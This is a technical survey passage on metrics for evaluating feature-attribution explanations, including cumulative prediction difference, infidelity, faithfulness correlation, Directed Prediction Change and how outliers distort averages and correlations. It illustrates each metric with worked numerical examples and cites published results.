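Some attribution methods, including many for time series, report how strongly a feature affects the output but not in which direction. A common test of these methods removes the K highest-ranked points together and measures the absolute change in the score. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that opposite effects then cancel.

Reversing the sign of x₂ in the running example gives s(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, with a score of 2 when every feature is 1. Removing the two most influential features, x₁ and x₂, changes the score by only 1, from 2 to 1. Removing x₁ and x₃ changes it by 4, from 2 to −2. An explanation that ranks x₁ and x₃ highest therefore gets a better faithfulness score, even though x₂ has twice the effect of x₃.

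Jang and colleagues instead remove the features one at a time and add up the absolute changes. For a single model score, their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ⁻¹ |s(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)|

where features with the largest absolute attributions go first. Higher values are better. Cumulative prediction preservation, or CPP, is the same sum with the smallest absolute attributions first, and lower values are better. The original versions add up the changes in all class probabilities, not just one.

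With K = 2, removing x₁ and x₂ gives a CPD of 3 + 2 = 5, while removing x₁ and x₃ gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the correct pair now scores higher. CPP reveals when a method assigns zero to features with a negative effect. The correct attribution, (3, −2, 1, 0), has a CPP of 1 because x₄ and x₃ are removed first. The vector (3, 0, 1, 0) ranks x₂ last with x₄, so its CPP is 2.

Jang and colleagues tested the metrics on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of patient records. In this table, Extrmask and ContraLSP are recent methods that learn which points to mask, and TIMING is a variant of Integrated Gradients that the paper introduces.

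| Method | Share of predictions kept after masking 10% of points (low is good) | CPD, K = 50 (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, sorted by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, sorted by absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The first two rows use the same attributions, sorted differently. Sorting by signed value removes the points that support the prediction and leaves those that oppose it, so the effects of the removed points don't cancel out and many predictions change. In a larger comparison of 14 methods, with 20% of points masked, Integrated Gradients ranked seventh on comprehensiveness but second on CPD. ContraLSP changed the most predictions but had the lowest CPD.

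This is good evidence that the older test can undervalue Integrated Gradients, but weaker evidence that CPD measures faithfulness better. Sorting by signed value is right for users who want to know what supports a prediction, while CPD suits those who want to know what influences it in either direction.

CPD also conflicted with recall and precision on an artificial data set in which the researchers had chosen the relevant points. ContraLSP recovered far more of those points than Integrated Gradients (recall of 0.851 against 0.433) and had slightly higher precision, but its CPD was lower (0.158 against 0.196). Jang and colleagues reply that a trained model may not rely on the planted points, which is a fair objection but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

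If the score only falls as features are removed, the steps add up to the total drop after K removals. In the original four-feature model, CPD at K = 2 is therefore 5 for both the correct attribution and the rival. For any additive model, removing all the features gives the same CPD in any order, so CPD is informative only when K is smaller than the number of features. It is best to report it for several values of K.

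Summing absolute changes also assumes that each change is caused by the feature just removed. Random fluctuations add up instead of canceling, and an isolated false response counts twice, once when the curve jumps and again when it returns. If the third value of the curve 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 were 100 instead of 1, CPD over all four steps would rise from 6 to 200.

Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative features can inflate CPD. They say that users should not exploit this, but the formula does not prevent it. Suppose four features contribute +4, +4, −4 and −4 to a logit, which the model converts to a probability. All four are equally influential, so no order is better than another. Removing the two positive features first gives a CPD of 1.00, because the probability is already near zero before the second removal. Alternating the signs returns the probability to 0.5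 after every second removal and gives a CPD of 1.93.

### Subtracting the effect of low-ranked features

Suppose the replacement value is so unsuitable that replacing any feature reduces the model score from 6 to 0. Every ranking then has the removal curve 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and an AOPC of 4.8. This is higher than the AOPC of the correct attribution with a sensible replacement value, so every ranking would look excellent if judged by AOPC alone. Removing the least relevant features first exposes the problem, because the curve falls just as steeply in that order.

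The area between the two curves, meaning the difference between their averages, is therefore 0 for every ranking. Under the original replacement value, it is 2.0 for the correct attribution and 1.6 for the rival. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, calls this measure the area between perturbation curves (ABPC). Others call it the degradation score or symmetric relevance gain.

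A random ordering should score close to zero, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes, because both curves then fall at the same rate on average. A negative area indicates that the attribution has the order backwards. The area still grows with the model score. Dividing it by the attainable range of AOPC, 2.0 here, corrects for that and gives 1.0 for the correct attribution and 0.8 for the rival.

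Subtraction removes only the damage common to both orders. Its proponents hoped that this would make rankings of attribution methods less dependent on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values on an ImageNet classifier, and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. It suggests that earlier, more favourable tests had included only replacement values that remove little information. An area near zero is also ambiguous, since either the attribution or the replacement value may be the cause.

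### Consistency across inputs

An average area can be high even when a method fails on some inputs, if it works very well on others. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) introduced the Perturbation Effect Size (PES) to complement existing metrics for time series. PES is the share of inputs on which the attribution separates relevant from irrelevant features in the right direction, minus the share on which it separates them in the wrong direction. If nine inputs out of ten have a positive area and one has a negative area, PES is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) instead proposes lowering the score when results differ between classes.

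PES counts only signs, so one extreme input cannot affect it more than any other input. For the same reason, a negligible difference between the curves counts as much as a large one. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, therefore combine PES with a measure of size, the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS):

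DDS = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the i-th points of the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. Dividing by the largest possible sum puts DDS between −1 and 1. If the model score is expressed as a fraction of its original value, DDS is 0.54 for the correct attribution and 0.42 for the rival.

The cubic weights make the early steps count most. With the 20 steps per curve that Šimić and colleagues describe, the first five carry about two thirds of the total weight. This suits models that rely on a few features, but it lowers scores when features are redundant. In the earlier example of s = max(x₁, x₂) with an ignored third feature, removing x₁ alone leaves s unchanged, so even the best ranking has a DDS of only 0.22.

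The Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the average DDS and PES, which is low if either one is low:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|) if DDS and PES have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

For the single input of the four-feature model, PES is 1, and CMI is 0.70 for the correct attribution and 0.59 for the rival. Because CMI uses absolute values, it is also 0.70 for the reversed attribution, (0, 1, 2, 3), which has a DDS of −0.54 and a PES of −1. Šimić and colleagues consider a consistent reversal useful, because a user can correct it by reversing the ranking. But a user can't tell from CMI alone that this is needed, so the signs of DDS and PES should be reported with it.

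The CMI is also less robust than PES. If nine inputs have a DDS of 0.1 and a tenth has −1, the average DDS is −0.01 while PES is 0.8. Because their signs conflict, the CMI is 0. Without the tenth input, it would be 0.18. Using the median DDS instead of the mean would keep the CMI at 0.18 with all ten inputs.

### Choosing replacement values by their scores

Šimić and colleagues used the CMI to compare 12 attribution methods and 23 ways of replacing values on five time-series data sets. They trained five networks of each of five types and replaced segments of two sizes. They also checked the metric by comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which has learned no relevant features. The highest CMI was 0.451 for the trained network and 0.006 for the untrained one. This difference would be expected from a sound metric, but the check covered only one type of network on one data set.

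Replacing values with zeros, the series average or the output of a Laplace filter worked well in most settings, but the best choice varied with the data set, the network and even the class. Šimić and colleagues therefore recommend ranking the attribution methods under several replacements and averaging the ranks, with each replacement weighted by the square of the highest CMI that any attribution method achieves with it. In their worked example, the highest CMI is 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series average, so random noise receives about 1% of the total weight.

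This procedure assumes that a replacement is more trustworthy when it separates high-ranked from low-ranked features more strongly. The assumption may favour attribution methods that resemble the replacement. Feature Ablation ranked first for four of the five network types. That may be because it is accurate, but it also works much like the test, since it replaces features and records the change in the output.

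As deliberate examples of bad practice, the study included two replacements that set values to plus or minus 100 times the largest absolute value in the series. Both had a CMI of 0 on the trained network used for the check, as intended. But they were among the highest-scoring replacements on Wafer, a data set for detecting faults in semiconductor production, and they also did well on the simplest type of network. Šimić and colleagues suspect that those simple networks had learned a spurious pattern that such extreme values trigger, but did not test this. A high CMI therefore does not guarantee that the altered inputs were realistic.

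## Comparing attributed amounts with observed changes

Removal curves ignore the sizes of the attributions, so even (1000, 2, 1, 0) gets full marks on the four-feature model. Other metrics therefore compare the attributed amounts with the changes in the score. Some check whether the amounts match, and others check only whether they rise and fall together.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the mean squared gap between the change an attribution predicts and the change the model shows:

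Infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

I is a random vector of the amounts subtracted from each feature, and E is the average over many such vectors. Iᵀφ is the predicted drop, the sum of each amount times that feature's attribution. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

For the four-feature model, the simplest version of the metric replaces one randomly chosen feature with 0. Every feature starts at 1, so the predicted drop equals the replaced feature's attribution. The last column doubles the correct attribution to (6, 4, 2, 0).

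| Feature replaced | Observed drop | Correct prediction | Rival prediction | Doubled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infidelity | | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The rival scores better than the doubled attribution on infidelity, but worse on AOPC (3.8 to 4.0) and on the Pearson correlation between attributions and drops (0.8 to 1). The better choice depends on the use. A lender listing the main reasons for a refusal needs the right order, which the doubled attribution gives. An analyst forecasting how far the score would fall without a feature would make smaller errors with the rival. The doubled attribution is no better as a forecast than assigning 0 to every feature, since both have an infidelity of 3.5.

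Infidelity is in squared units, so doubling both the model score and the attributions quadruples it. Squaring also gives large gaps extra weight, so one extreme response can dominate the average.

### The perturbations determine the best attribution

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations I are the explanatory variables, the observed drops Δ = s(x) − s(x − I) are the outcome, and the attributions are the coefficients. Setting the derivative of the mean squared gap to zero gives

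E[I(Iᵀφ − Δ)] = 0

and therefore

φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[IΔ]

The solution is unique if the matrix E[IIᵀ] is invertible. When the metric replaces one feature at a time in the running example, this matrix is ¼ times the identity and E[IΔ] is ¼ × (3, 2, 1, 0), so φ* is (3, 2, 1, 0). Yeh and colleagues write φ* as an average of Integrated Gradients over the perturbations, weighted by IIᵀ, and compare it to the smoothing in SmoothGrad.

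Both terms of the solution depend on how the evaluator draws I. Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar attributions are optimal, each under its own kind of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Replace all features at once | Any attribution that adds up to the total drop |
| Change one feature by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| Replace one feature at a time | The drop from removing each feature alone |
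| Replace random subsets, weighted as in SHAP | Shapley values |

Replacing all the features at once is the weakest test. The rival attribution passes it perfectly, and so does (0, 0, 0, 6), which attributes the whole change to the feature the model ignores.

The other tests also disagree on models with interactions. For s = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), replacing either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, while replacing both lowers it by 1. The best attribution is (0, 0) if the metric replaces one feature at a time, (0.5, 0.5) under the Shapley weighting, and (⅓, ⅓) if the metric draws each of the three possible subsets equally often. In the last case, the infidelity is still 0.11, because no pair of numbers can match all three drops.

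Unlike removal curves, infidelity can show whether redundant features receive similar credit, provided the perturbations remove them both separately and together. In this example, attributions of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) produce the same ranking and therefore the same removal curve, but on these three subsets the near-equal split has an infidelity of 0.17 and the unequal one 0.33.

Like raw AOPC, infidelity is hard to compare across models because its lowest attainable value depends on the model. When Yeh and colleagues retrained a digit classifier to resist adversarial inputs, the infidelity of the gradient fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and the scores of the other seven methods also fell. A smoother model is easier to describe with one number per feature, so the improvement came from the model rather than the attribution methods.

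### Results on images, and a test with people

For images, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. They computed the attribution that minimises infidelity for this perturbation and compared it with existing methods:

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises infidelity for random squares | 0.46 | 2.27 |
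| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 |
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 |

The method in the first row scored best because it minimises the quantity that the table reports. When Yeh and colleagues switched to SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Such comparisons confirm that each method minimises the measure it was derived to minimise, but they can't establish that one method is more faithful in general.

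A small experiment with people provides more independent evidence. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each model used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and about as often as chance (47% to 53%) with three gradient-based methods. However, the perturbations removed one half of the image at a time, so the attribution that minimised infidelity showed how much the model relied on each half, which is what the participants had to guess. The result supports infidelity when its perturbations match what the user wants to know, but provides little evidence about other cases.

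Evaluators also have to match the formula to the type of attribution. Multiplying by I works only if φ is a rate per unit of change, as a gradient is. SHAP and Integrated Gradients values already include the distance from the replacement value. If x₁ were 2 instead of 1, replacing it with 0 would lower the score by 6. Multiplying the gradient by the change gives the correct prediction, 2 × 3 = 6, but the SHAP value is already 6, so multiplying it by 2 gives 12, which is wrong. For baseline-oriented attributions, Yeh and colleagues therefore use a vector z instead of I in the prediction, with 1 for each replaced feature and 0 for the rest.

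### Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

Ancona and colleagues had earlier defined a stricter property. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every subset S of exactly n features,

Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = s(x) − s(x without S)

When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. A method that assigns each feature the drop in output from removing that feature alone satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. In the running example, the doubled attribution fails sensitivity-n for every n.

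None of the methods Ancona and colleagues compared can satisfy the property at every subset size on a nonlinear model, so they measure how closely each one comes. For each of 1,000 inputs, they draw 100 random subsets of n features and calculate the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the drops. They then average the correlations over the inputs, and repeat this for n from one to about 80% of the features. The exact property requires the right amounts, but correlation ignores scale, so the doubled attribution gets a perfect 1.

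Removing one feature at a time did best for subsets of one feature (n = 1), but its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, or the similar but faster DeepLIFT, for measuring the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods did equally well at almost every subset size because the network behaved almost linearly.

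Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a single subset size k and let the evaluator choose the replacement value. Their metric is now usually called faithfulness correlation:

Faithfulness correlation = corr over S with |S| = k of (Σᵢ∈S φᵢ, s(x) − s(x with S replaced))

With pairs of features, the rival scores 0.8, and the correct and doubled attributions score 1. The attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) also scores 1, even though it credits x₄, which the model ignores. It adds 1 to every correct value. Because all subsets have the same size, this raises every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

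Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. Even with only six pairs in the running example, an evaluator who drew three could get very different results for the rival. The pairs {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₃, x₄} give a correlation of 0.96, while {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃} give 0.

### Correlations for single features

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, remove one feature at a time and correlate the drops in the predicted class's probability with the attributions:

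Faithfulness estimate = corr over i of (φᵢ, s(x) − s(x without feature i))

This needs only one model run per feature plus one for the original input, with no random sampling, but it misses effects that appear only when several features change together. For s = max(x₁, x₂), both drops are 0, so the correlation is undefined.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed a network that adds up separate terms, each with its own coefficient. They can remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, without choosing a replacement value. This avoids giving the network unfamiliar inputs, but it also favours their network in comparisons with LIME and SHAP, because the coefficient they set to zero is also the attribution being tested.

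Monotonicity correlation avoids relying on a single replacement value in a different way. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, argue that a feature matters in proportion to how imprecise the prediction would be if its value were unknown. They let the feature vary over its distribution p while the others stay fixed, and average the resulting loss ℓ:

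eᵢ = ∫ ℓ(s(x), s(x with xᵢ = v)) p(v) dv

Monotonicity correlation = Spearman correlation of |φᵢ| and eᵢ

The Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. Suppose each feature in the running example is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss is the squared difference in score. Then e is (4.5, 2, 0.5, 0), and the correct attribution scores 1 while the rival scores 0.8. Because the metric ranks attributions by absolute value, (−3, −2, −1, 0) also scores 1, although every non-zero attribution has the wrong sign.

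Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez pair this metric with non-sensitivity, the number of features that have zero attribution although the model uses them, or non-zero attribution although it does not. Non-sensitivity is 0 for the correct attribution and 1 for (4, 3, 2, 1), so it detects the false credit that the correlations miss. A metric in the benchmark *BEExAI* (2024) is also called monotonicity, but it measures whether more important features bring larger marginal improvements.

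### Rescaling infidelity

Some attribution methods produce useful proportions on an arbitrary scale, and plain infidelity penalises them heavily. The usual remedy is to multiply the predicted drops by the factor that fits the observed drops best. Writing P for the predicted drop Iᵀφ, the factor and the rescaled metric are

β = E[PΔ] / E[P²]

Rescaled infidelity = E[(βP − Δ)²]

Yeh and colleagues applied such an optimal scaling in their own experiments, but software may not apply it by default. *Metrics*, part of the documentation for the attribution library Captum, lists normalisation as an option of the infidelity function that is off by default. The library Quantus also leaves normalisation off by default. Two studies that both report "infidelity" may therefore have measured different things.

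For the doubled attribution, β is 0.5 and rescaling brings its infidelity to 0. The rival barely improves, from 0.50 to 0.48, because its problem is the proportions. The following table compares five attributions under single-feature removal:

| Attribution | AOPC | Pearson correlation | Infidelity | Rescaled infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (3, 2, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival (2, 3, 1, 0) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
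| Doubled (6, 4, 2, 0) | 4.0 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Shifted (4, 3, 2, 1) | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Negated (−3, −2, −1, 0) | 2.0 | −1 | 14 | 0 |

The most serious problem is in the last row, where the best-fitting factor for the negated attribution is −1, so rescaling turns the worst attribution in the table into a perfect one. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring β to be positive, or can at least report its sign. Rescaling is stricter than a Pearson correlation in one respect, since it does not correct for a constant added to every attribution.

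Rescaling also hides inconsistency between inputs. If a method doubles its attributions for one loan applicant and halves them for another, a separate β for each applicant corrects both, and the scores don't reflect the difference in scale. A reader who compares amounts across applicants would be misled. Using one β for the whole data set would keep that difference in the scores.

For an attribution of all zeros, β is 0/0. The source code of attribench, another evaluation library, sets β to 0 in this case, so the score is the mean squared drop, which is 3.5 here. No attribution can score worse after rescaling, because rescaling uses the best β, and β = 0 would give any attribution this same score.

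### Sampling error

With four features, evaluators can easily average over every possible single removal. An image has far too many subsets for that, so they estimate infidelity from a random sample of perturbations. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. For the doubled attribution, whose true infidelity is 3.5, it is 1.1 with 10 draws, the default in both Captum and Quantus, and 0.11 with 1,000, the number Yeh and colleagues used for each image.

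Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured this error on photographs of skin lesions. They generated 640 perturbations, repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 640 from them, and recorded how much infidelity varied between samples. The ranges for different attribution methods overlapped strongly, and the true uncertainty was probably greater because all the samples came from the same pool. Methods with overlapping ranges can sometimes still be compared. If every method is tested on the same perturbations, some of the random error affects all of them equally and cancels out in the differences.

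### Adding direction to removal curves

Iselborn and colleagues propose a cheaper test without random sampling, based on removal curves. Its starting point is the prediction change (PC), the step in the model score when the t-th feature on the list disappears:

PCₜ = s(x⁽ᵗ⁾) − s(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

With a good baseline-oriented attribution, the score falls steeply at the start of the removal curve. Gradients do badly on this test, even on linear models, where they describe the effect of small changes exactly. If x₁ is −1 instead of 1 in the running example and the replacement value is still 0, the gradient remains (3, 2, 1, 0), which correctly implies that raising x₁ raises the score. Replacing x₁ with 0 therefore raises the score from 0 to 3, so the removal curve starts by going up, which makes the gradient appear wrong.

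On average, the penalty cancels the gradient's gains. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so the removal order never changes. If each removed feature is replaced with its average, values above and below the average balance out, so the average drop in the logit is exactly zero after any number of removals. The average drop is also zero for a random order. Iselborn and colleagues computed attributions for logits and evaluated them on predicted probabilities, so the cancellation may not be exact, but they found that the gradient scored only marginally better than random attributions.

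Their Directed Prediction Change (DPC) multiplies each step by two signs:

DPCₜ = sign(φᵢ) × sign(dᵢ) × PCₜ

Here i is the feature replaced at step t, and dᵢ is the direction of the perturbation. If dᵢ is read as the amount removed, xᵢ minus its replacement value, negative steps are good, as Iselborn and colleagues intend. In the example, PC gives steps of 3, −2, −1 and 0. The amount removed from x₁ is −1, so DPC reverses the sign of the first step and gives −3, −2, −1 and 0. The gradient now gets full credit for each feature. When a step replaces several features at once, such as an image patch, the metric sums their attributions and the amounts removed before taking the signs. The score is the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, with extra weight on early steps. Higher scores are better.

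### Results for 4,744 explanation settings

Iselborn and colleagues tested DPC on credit records with 20 features and on skin-lesion images, using a linear model and a deep network for each. They tried 4,744 combinations of model and settings across seven attribution methods and two simple references. LIME accounted for 4,530 of these, so they analysed it separately.

DPC worked as intended on linear models, where the gradient scored much better than the other methods. Removing the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline makes Integrated Gradients more like a local attribution. This change lowered its PC and raised its DPC on the deep networks, though the effect was weaker on images.

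They then compared DPC with infidelity under small Gaussian noise, which also tests local behaviour. Since low infidelity and high DPC are good, agreement appears as a negative Spearman correlation:

| Data and model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit records, deep network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
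| Skin images, deep network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

For LIME on the deep credit model, settings that scored well on DPC mostly scored badly on infidelity, and vice versa. Iselborn and colleagues point out that many of the infidelity scores there were nearly identical, and that some heavily regularised versions of LIME assigned almost nothing to any feature. Those versions had the worst infidelity scores, but their DPC scores were near zero, above those of some explanations that pointed in the wrong direction. They prefer the DPC ranking because a user can recognise an empty explanation more easily than a plausible but wrong one. This is reasonable, but it does not show which metric ranked the remaining settings correctly. The moderate correlations elsewhere suggest that DPC and infidelity measure related properties, but do not show that they measure the same one.

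The reduction in computation is clearer. DPC needed 40 model runs per image, 20 for each removal order, compared with 640 for infidelity. On the same graphics processor, the median running time fell from 5,714 seconds for infidelity to 577 for DPC, a speed-up of 9.91, and the mean speed-up was 8.30. This advantage depends on how precisely the evaluator wants to estimate infidelity. At the libraries' default of 10 perturbations, infidelity would need fewer model runs than DPC, but its sampling error would be much larger. PC and DPC can share the same model runs, so an evaluator can compute both in little more time than one.

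### Where Directed Prediction Change is suitable

DPC suits local attributions, such as gradients and SmoothGrad, especially for tabular data where each step replaces a single feature. Iselborn and colleagues also count LIME as local. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, PC is the better choice. On the linear credit model, DPC often rated a version of SHAP below random attributions, even though SHAP values are correct for a linear model. This happens because of how the formula handles signs. If x₁ is −1, its SHAP value is −3. The two negative signs cancel in the formula, so the rise of 3 stays positive and counts against a correct attribution.

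Unlike infidelity, DPC uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so it gives the doubled attribution the same score as the correct one. DPC therefore cannot replace infidelity for checking whether the amounts are right.

DPC corrects the direction of each change but not its size. Suppose x₁ in the running example is 0.1 and the other features are 1. Replacing x₁ now lowers the score by only 0.3, although x₁ has the largest gradient. The gradient's order gives steps of −0.3, −2, −1 and 0, while the rival's gives −2, −0.3, −1 and 0. The rival gets the better DPC because its larger drop comes first. The gradient's infidelity is still 0, as it is on any linear model. The risk of such a misranking is greatest for features whose values are close to the replacement value.

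Images add two difficulties. Replacing a patch may brighten some of its pixels and darken others, and summing over the patch before taking the sign can cancel opposing effects. Replacing whole patches also produces unfamiliar inputs, and Iselborn and colleagues suspect this weakened their results on the skin images. They suggest trying small local changes instead of baseline replacement but have not yet tested this.

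## How extreme model responses distort averages and correlations

AOPC, infidelity and faithfulness correlation each combine many model responses into one score, usually with a mean or a Pearson correlation, and the calculation used affects how far one extreme response can move the score. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes ten metrics in a common notation. Six of them average the responses along a removal or insertion curve, and some of these can use the ratio of two model outputs. The other four correlate attributions with responses, but infidelity is among them only because *DeepFaith* replaces its squared difference with a correlation.

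### Influence and breakdown

An outlier is a value far from most of the others in the same calculation. It may be an error or a correct record of unusual behaviour by the model.

The influence function measures how much a statistic R moves when a small share η of extra data, all at one point z, enters the distribution F. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), a paper on financial data, gives the standard definition:

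IF(z) = lim as η → 0 of [R((1 − η)F + ηδ_z) − R(F)] / η

Here δ_z is a distribution with all its weight at z. *Asymptotic expected sensitivity function and its applications to nonparametric correlation estimators* (2024) describes the influence function as a kind of derivative, and the sensitivity function as its finite-sample counterpart. If 1% of the responses equal z, the statistic moves by roughly 0.01 × IF(z).

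For a mean μ, the formula gives IF(z) = z − μ, which has no upper limit. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) shows that for the median of a standard normal distribution, the influence is √(π/2), or about 1.25, in either direction. A value of 1,000 therefore moves the median no further than a value of 3. Infidelity averages squared gaps, so the influence of a gap g is g² minus the mean squared gap, and doubling a large gap roughly quadruples its effect.

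The breakdown point is the share of bad values a statistic can tolerate before they can move it arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one bad value is enough to do this in a sample of any size. The breakdown point is one half for the median and 10% for a trimmed mean that discards the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of values.

The model score determines how extreme a response can be. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so changing one of 100 drops in probability can move their mean by at most 0.02, but logits have no such limit. Suppose removing a feature lowers one input's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's from 0.999999 to 0.5. The drops in probability are 0.4 and 0.5, but the drops in logit are 2.2 and 13.8, so the second input counts about six times as much in a logit average. Probabilities have the opposite weakness, because a fall from 0.999999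 to 0.999 halves the logit but hardly changes the average drop in probability.

### Squared gaps

Suppose two attribution methods each predict the score drop in 100 comparisons. Method A is off by 0.1 in 99 of them and by 10 in the last. Method B is off by 0.5 every time.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.01 | 0.25 | B |
| Median squared error | 0.01 | 0.25 | A |
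| Mean squared error after trimming 10% at each end | 0.01 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean squared error with errors capped at 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.50 | A |
| Largest absolute error | 10 | 0.5 | B |

Both conclusions are defensible, since A is closer in 99 comparisons out of 100 and B never makes a large error. Much of B's win on the first row comes from squaring the errors. B has the lower mean squared error once A's one large error exceeds 4.9, but it has the lower mean absolute error only once that error exceeds 40.

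Some researchers square the responses on purpose. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, modified the prediction gap, which adds noise to a set of features S and averages the absolute change in the score. Their squared prediction gap is

PG²(x, S) = E[(s(x′) − s(x))²]

The main reason for averaging squared rather than absolute changes was that an exact average of absolute changes is hard to compute for an ensemble of decision trees. The square expands into a sum over pairs of leaves, the end points of the trees. Each term multiplies two leaf values by the probability that the noisy input reaches both leaves. If the noise is independent across features, that probability is a product of simple interval probabilities, one for each feature. The calculation needs no random sampling, and its running time grows with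 the square of the number of tree nodes.

Exact calculation is useful when a model's output jumps rarely, because random sampling can miss the jumps. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so noise may have no effect in most draws and a large effect in a few. A jump with a probability of 1% will be missing from about 37% of samples of 100 draws. Given the same running time as the exact method, random sampling had a normalised error of 0.13 on single trees but 0.01 on larger ensembles, so the exact method has less of an advantage on larger ensembles.

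Squaring can also change which features rank as most important. Suppose noise on x₁ always changes the score by 0.1, while noise on x₂ changes the score by 1 in 5% of draws and has no effect in the rest. The mean absolute change is 0.10 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂, but the mean squared change is 0.01 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂, which reverses the ranking. The median change for x₂ is 0, the same as for a feature the model doesn't use.

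Gajewski and colleagues argue that giving large changes more weight is generally desirable when the aim is a concise explanation. Their results only partly support this. Rankings they built to maximise the squared gap beat SHAP on that measure on average, as one would expect, but SHAP did better under remove-and-retrain, a test that deletes features and retrains the model.

### A correlation produced by one point

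A single extreme comparison can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the other comparisons show none. Suppose the predicted and observed drops in nine comparisons take every combination of the values 0, 1 and 2. The predictions are useless, and the Pearson correlation is 0. Adding a tenth comparison at (20, 20) raises it to 0.98. The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, rises only to 0.29, and Kendall's to 0.25.

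For this arrangement, the Pearson correlation is d²/(d² + nσ²), where d is the outlier's distance from the average of the other points on each axis (19), n is the total number of points (10), and σ² is the variance of the other points on each axis (2/3). Adding more ordinary points reduces the outlier's effect only slowly. With eleven copies of the grid and the same outlier (100 points in total), the Pearson correlation is still 0.84, while Spearman's is 0.03.

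This problem remains when probabilities are used instead of logits. Dividing every number in the example by 100 brings all the drops below 1 but leaves the correlation at 0.98, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the data. If almost all the drops in probability are near 0.01, a drop of 0.2 is an extreme outlier.

An outlier can also make a correct attribution look wrong. In the four-feature model, the correct attribution (3, 2, 1, 0) matches the observed drops. If replacing the unused feature x₄ produced a false drop of 100, the Pearson correlation would fall from 1 to −0.76 and the Spearman correlation from 1 to −0.2. With only four features, one bad measurement can greatly change even a rank correlation.

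*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* reports that the influence function is unbounded for Pearson's correlation and bounded for Kendall's, Spearman's, and the quadrant correlation. The quadrant correlation records only whether both values in a pair lie on the same side of their medians. Of the three bounded influence functions, Spearman's has the largest bound.

The breakdown point is harder to define for a correlation, because no contamination can push it beyond −1 or 1. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* describes Grize's two definitions for rank correlations. Under one, Spearman's correlation has a breakdown point of only 0.1 for one distribution. Even when each bad value has bounded influence, a modest share of bad values can make the result useless.

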